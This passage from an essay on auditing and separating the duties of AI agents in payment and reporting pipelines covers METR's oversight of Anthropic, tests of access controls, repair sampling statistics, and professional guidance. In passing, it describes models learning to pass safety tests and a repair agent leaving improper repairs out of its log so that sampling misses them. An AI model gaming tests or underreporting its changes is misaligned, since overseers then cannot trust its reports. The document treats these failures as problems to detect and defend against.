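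Redaction can also change the impression a single figure gives. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the public report stated that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research by less than a factor of two. That wording would also fit a speedup of 1.2, but the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

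People disagree about whether METR is independent enough. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because it has too few staff and Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. An accountant with such ties to a client might have to decline the audit.

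METR's published criticism suggests that it does not simply approve what Anthropic writes. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment from Anthropic for its assessment of research speed, although it accepted free tokens for the work. METR was therefore free of the most obvious pressure on the Gujarat auditors. Gyges's point about access still stands, because METR has not yet had to publish a conclusion that could stop Anthropic from releasing a model.

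Full independence would not be enough to make an audit reliable either. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that it is premature to talk of auditing AI companies until they make structured claims that anyone can clearly confirm or refute. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control, and models may simply have learned in training to do well on the existing tests. Auditors therefore have to rely on judgement, which outsiders cannot check if the evidence is secret.

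Auditors could check some narrower claims now. For example, a developer could let METR draw a random sample of incidents from its monitoring logs and publish the share that the monitors missed, while keeping the details confidential. As with the Gujarat backchecks, the party being examined would not choose the cases. METR would still need a source other than the monitors' alerts to find the missed incidents.

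## Testing the separation, and what to do where duties cannot be separated

The payment company now has separate accounts for its agents, a second record of their runs, a repair procedure and a verifier that the security team controls. Any of these can stop working without anyone noticing. An administrator might restore an old access list after an outage, or a new build script might run under an account that can still write to the manifest. Four tests can reveal such faults, and someone outside the teams that run the agents should carry them out.

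### Trying the forbidden writes

The duty matrix and the inventory of records determine which accounts must not be able to write to which records. The tester logs in with each role's credentials, from the machine where that role normally runs, and attempts every forbidden write. For example, the tester uses the first agent's credentials to try to edit an approved test, switch off a test in the settings, change a stored result, delete part of a run record, approve a release and grant the account new permissions. The attempts should target dummy entries with the same permissions as the real ones, so that a successful write does no damage. Seven records and five roles make 35 combinations, which a script can test every night.

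If a forbidden write succeeds, the separation has failed. Other failures are less obvious:

- The system refuses the write only because the password has expired. To rule this out, the tester also tries a write that the role is allowed to make.
- The system refuses the write but doesn't log the attempt, so nobody would learn that an agent had been trying.
- The agent can't edit the manifest but can edit a script that the release manager's account runs every night. The tester therefore has to list the programs that can write to each protected record and try to edit those too.

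*Agentic AI workflows in financial reporting* (2026), a guide from the accounting firm KPMG, includes the question of whether agents have their own user IDs or run under a shared service account. If two roles share an account, the company fails the separation test without needing to run it.

### Planting alterations and improper repairs

The first test doesn't show whether anyone would notice a bad change by a party that has permission to make it. To find out, the tester plants known faults and counts how many the controls catch. COSO likewise suggests simulated adversarial exercises as a way to find problems that routine monitoring misses. For the payment service, the tester might plant:

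- a run record that reports 240 passes when there were 237
- a run record with one tool call missing
- a proposed manifest entry whose hash comes from the test suite that the release check has just rejected
- a proposed entry that cites a real approval, but for a different version of the tests

The first two faults test the comparison with the second record, and the others test the people who approve repairs. The tester should mix in some sound proposals, because an approver who rejected everything would catch every bad one. The planted entries should belong to a dummy release that can't reach customers.

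The test fails if a planted fault goes undetected, or if it sets off an alarm that nobody answers before the next release. For the altered run records, the company can compare its detection rate with the best *Hearsay* test, in which the two-way comparison flagged 64 of 66 alterations. A much lower rate suggests a fault in the company's set-up.

Catching every planted fault is weaker evidence than it seems. Controls that catch only 86% of faults still have about a 5% chance of catching 20 out of 20. The result also applies only to the kinds of fault the tester thought of.

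### Redoing a sample of repairs

In the third test, a reviewer picks some real repairs at random and uses the original artifact, the old entry and the cited evidence to work out what each new value should have been. The reviewer looks at the value the repairer entered only after doing this, because seeing it earlier would tempt them to agree.

When a company uses AI to match accounting entries with supporting documents, COSO considers managers to be relying on the AI if they approve the matches after seeing only its output. COSO does not count it as reliance if a person repeats the matching, for all the entries or a sample, and documents the review. Similarly, someone who approves a repair after reading only the repairer's explanation is relying on the repairer.

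A repair is improper if the value is wrong, the evidence doesn't support it, or no authorized person approved the repair. The reviewer should also count a repair as improper if the original is missing. Otherwise, a repairer could hide bad repairs by losing the originals.

If a share *p* of all repairs is improper, the chance that a random sample of *n* contains none is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

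p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For a clean sample of 60, the bound is about 4.9%. The company can be fairly confident that fewer than one repair in twenty is improper, but a rate of 4% would still produce a clean sample about 9% of the time. To bring the bound down to 1%, the company needs

n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

which means 299 repairs without an improper one. Dividing 3 by the sample size gives nearly the same bounds.

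The table shows how likely a sample is to contain at least one improper repair:

| Share of repairs that are improper | Sample of 20 | Sample of 60 | Sample of 299 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 64% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 18% | 45% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 6% | 26% |

If the reviewer finds one improper repair among the 60, the upper bound rises to about 7.7%. It also rises if the reviewer misses some improper repairs. A reviewer who recognises only 80% of them and finds none in 60 can claim an upper bound of about 6.1%.

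The formula assumes that the reviewer samples only a small fraction of the company's repairs. If there were only 200 repairs in total, a clean sample of 60 would mean, at the same confidence, that at most 8 of the 200, or 4%, were improper. A company with 40 repairs a year should check them all.

The bound also limits only the number of improper repairs, not the harm they do. One bad change to the duplicate-payment test could do more harm than a hundred wrong labels. The payment company should therefore redo every repair to the expected values for its payment tests and sample the rest.

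### Reconciling the list of repairs

This arithmetic works only if every repair could have been sampled. Suppose the second agent makes 300 repairs, 30 of them improper, and lists only the 270 proper ones. A reviewer who samples 60 from that list will find nothing wrong and report an upper bound of 4.9%, although the true rate is 10%. With a larger sample from the list, the reviewer will report a bound even further below the true rate, with the same confidence.

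The sample is worthless because it would be clean no matter how many improper repairs the agent left out of its log. The omissions need not be deliberate. The agent might log changes it classifies as corrections but leave out those it classifies as tidying up.

The fourth test is therefore to compare the repairer's list with one that the repairer did not write, such as the storage system's log of every write to the manifest. A change found only in the storage log is an unreported repair, while an entry found only in the repairer's list describes a repair that never took place. Nightly snapshots can be used instead of the log, but they miss changes reversed the same day.

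The company should disregard the sample's result until someone has explained every difference. It can avoid the problem in later reviews by drawing the sample from the storage log.

### When one party has to hold two duties

A company with two engineers and one agent can't fill every role in the matrix with a different party. It can add compensating controls, but each leaves a gap:

| Control | In a small pipeline | What it fails to replace |
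|---|---|---|
| After-the-fact reconciliation | An engineer compares each day's changes with the approvals | Prevention, since a bad release may already have reached customers |
| Random outside review | An engineer from another team or company redoes a sample of repairs every quarter | A check on every change |
| Rotation | A different person or a fresh agent takes over repairs each week | Separation at any given moment, since one party still holds both duties |
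| Narrower permissions | The agent can propose manifest entries for one component and write nothing else | A judgement about whether a permitted change is correct |
| Deterministic scripts | A fixed program converts dates and line endings | A decision about which value is wrong |

The more often the company reconciles, the less harm an error can do before it is caught. Suppose a faulty release double-charges one payment in a thousand at a service that handles 50,000 payments a day. Daily reconciliation would limit the damage to about 50 double charges, while monthly reconciliation could allow about 1,500.

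Rotating duties among people works partly because a successor may discover what the previous person hid. A new agent that reads the old agent's notes may accept the mistakes in them. To get any benefit, the company has to start the new agent in a fresh context and give it the original records. Even then, an agent on the same model may misread the records in the same way.

Scripts are the best replacement for an agent that makes routine repairs. COSO advises organisations to ask whether generative AI is the right tool, because deterministic automation is sometimes more reliable and less risky. A script does the same thing every time, which makes it easier to test, although a bug will affect every record it processes. The agent must not be able to edit the script, or it could still make any repair.

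The two engineers can combine several of these controls. The agent writes the code and proposes changes to the tests, and a hosted service runs the tests and keeps a history that the agent can't rewrite. The engineer who did not assign the task approves any change to an expected value. Every quarter, an outsider redoes a random sample of repairs from the service's history. An engineer who works alone would have to both assign the task and approve the change, so the outside review would matter more.

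### The case against more separation

Separating duties takes time. An agent may need ten minutes to fix a bug that charges customers twice. If a verifier, a test owner and a release manager then take three hours each in turn, customers will go on paying twice for another nine hours.

It also costs computing power, about 126,000 extra tokens per run for Sion and April's full verifier.

Each handover also loses context, because the party that made a change knows why, while the next party must infer the reason from the record. The UK's Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates auditors, warns in *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) that a chain of components can distort information even when each one works properly. It therefore suggests cutting unnecessary steps.

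False alarms accumulate as well. If four independent checks each wrongly stop 5% of good releases, together they stop

1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 19%

Real checks can be much worse at first, as Sion and April found with their faulty test harness. The risks of AI monitoring that COSO lists include alert fatigue, in which people miss real incidents among false alarms.

More reviewers can even catch fewer faults if each leaves the work to the others. Suppose a reviewer who knows that nobody else will look catches 80% of faults. If three reviewers each assume that the other two are reading carefully and catch only 30%, together they catch

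1 − 0.7³ ≈ 66%

Agents can have a similar problem. KPMG warns that an agent may rely on another agent's flawed output because checking it is not part of its task.

The FRC also points out that an audit should reduce overall risk, which doesn't require every tool to be flawless. If an AI procedure would lower the risk of a wrong audit opinion much more than the alternatives, an audit firm may reasonably tolerate more errors in the procedure's output. By the same reasoning, a software company that delays every repair until several parties have checked it could end up with a less reliable service.

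### A rule that depends on harm

These objections have little force when separation only means removing a permission that an agent doesn't need. The first agent never needed write access to the manifest to fix the code, so taking it away adds no step, delay or tokens. The objections apply to separations that add another party. For those, the company can use a simple rule:

add the party if p × d × L > c

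Here *p* is the chance that a change contains an error nobody would otherwise notice, *d* is the chance that the extra party catches it, *L* is the loss the error would cause before someone discovered it, and *c* is the cost of the extra check, including delay and false alarms.

The company will have to guess *p* and *d* at first. It can improve its estimate of *d* by planting faults, and its estimate of *p* for repairs by using the sample of repairs. COSO's criteria for choosing controls can help it estimate *L*. The criteria are how much damage an error could do, how fast it could spread and how hard it would be to detect.

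Professional guidance supports the principle behind the rule, though not this formula. The FRC bases the extent of review partly on the harm a missed error could do to the audit. Deloitte's summary, *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI*, advises companies to match review, approval and segregation of duties to the risk of each use.

The rule includes delay, computing cost and false alarms in *c*, but it doesn't solve the loss of context or unclear responsibility. To preserve context, the producer should hand over the specification and the evidence along with the work. To keep responsibility clear, the company should name one person who answers for each approval instead of adding approvers.

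### Three worked tiers

Suppose an automated verifier costs $5 per change and a human approval costs $60, and that either would catch half of the errors. With invented figures for three kinds of work, the rule gives:

| | Formatting utility | Monthly sales report | Payment system |
|---|---|---|---|
| What an unnoticed error could do | Leave code untidy | Lead managers to order the wrong stock | Charge customers twice |
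| *p*, chance of such an error | 2% | 1% | 0.5% |
| *L*, loss before discovery | $50 | $4,000 | $200,000 |
| *p* × *d* × *L* | $0.50 | $20 | $500 |
| Extra parties worth adding | None | Verifier | Verifier and human approver |

One agent can write the formatting utility, test it and correct its labels. The company keeps old versions so it can undo a change, and an engineer reviews a few changes each month.

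One agent writes the monthly sales report, and a separate verifier recalculates the totals from the sales database. A script handles routine format changes. Paying a person to approve every change isn't worthwhile, but a person should approve the occasional correction to an expected total.

In the payment system, the producer, repairer and verifier have separate accounts, and people approve the tests and each release. Even if the verifier catches half of the errors, a human approver who catches half of the rest saves an average of $250 per change, well above the $60 cost. The saving will be smaller if the verifier and approver tend to miss the same errors.

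The company attempts the forbidden writes on the payment system every night and plants faults every quarter. Each year, it also redoes all repairs to the payment tests' expected values and a random sample of 299 other repairs, or all the other repairs if there are fewer than 299. In an emergency, it can let an engineer restore the last approved version without waiting for new approvals. This stops the double charges while the fix goes through the normal checks, provided that version doesn't have the same bug.

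An artifact's tier depends on what people use it for. If the payment company starts using the formatting utility to convert the dates on test approvals, a misread date could hide a late approval, so the utility then belongs in the top tier. Someone other than the artifact's producer should assign the tier and review it whenever the inventory shows a new use.

### What professional guidance covers

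Four professional bodies and firms published guidance on AI and financial reporting or auditing in 2026. The latest is a practice aid from the American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), the US accountants' professional body. One of its two sections covers companies' use of AI, and the other covers auditors' own tools (Umesh, 2026, *AICPA issues AI guidance for financial statement auditors*). The AICPA still plans to publish more detailed advice on evaluating audit evidence when a company uses AI (Bacudo, 2026, *AICPA issues two-part AI guidance for financial auditors*). That advice would be the most relevant to evidence that agents produce.

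| Guidance | Main audience | On dividing duties | On who may repair metadata |
|---|---|---|---|
| COSO, February 2026 | Organisations that use generative AI | Separate configuring an AI system from approving or reviewing its output | Silent |
| FRC, March 2026 | Audit firms that build AI tools | The chapters on risks and mitigations discuss independent review but not segregation of duties | Those chapters are silent |
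| KPMG, 2026 | Companies that use agents in financial reporting | Look for conflicts before deploying agents that work together | Silent |
| AICPA, October 2026 | Auditors of financial statements | Bacudo reports advice on internal controls and on supervising auditors' use of AI | Detailed advice on evidence still to come |

KPMG addresses the conflict between agents' duties most directly. It warns that an agent workflow can merge previously separate roles into a single process, and that the risk grows when the agents share a model, because one flaw can affect them all. The FRC is less concerned about shared models. It says that a different model may catch what the first one missed, but that the same model can also review its own output meaningfully if the prompt gives it different priorities.

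Sion and April's results give the FRC some support, since a fresh instance of the same model caught faults that the producer's tests had missed. But their reviewer had a fresh context as well as a new task, so a new prompt alone may achieve less. KPMG's warning still applies to errors that come from the model itself, such as both instances misreading the specification in the same way.

Many companies that buy agents from a vendor rely on a SOC 1 report, in which an auditor examines a service provider's controls that matter for its customers' financial reporting. KPMG also warns that a standard report may not cover the risks specific to agents, and that AI certifications generally don't address the risks in a company's own reporting process. A customer should therefore still test whether the vendor's agent can make the forbidden writes in the customer's own systems.

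The guidance covers keeping records in much more detail than correcting them. COSO wants organisations to record where data came from and to measure how complete that information is, and KPMG asks how companies retain and review logs of agents' actions. Neither specifies who may change an incorrect entry.

In one of COSO's examples, an AI workflow assigned audit work to reviewers according to their expertise, but an incorrect tag sent one project to a junior employee. COSO's remedy was a second check before the system assigned high-risk work. That would help catch another wrong assignment, but anyone able to edit the tags could still influence who reviewed the work.

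COSO sets a stricter rule in another example, where an AI agent posts accounting entries automatically when its confidence exceeds a threshold. Any change to that threshold requires approval from several parties, logged evidence and sampling of the results afterwards. The payment company could apply the same rule to the hashes in its manifest and to any label that determines who reviews a change.
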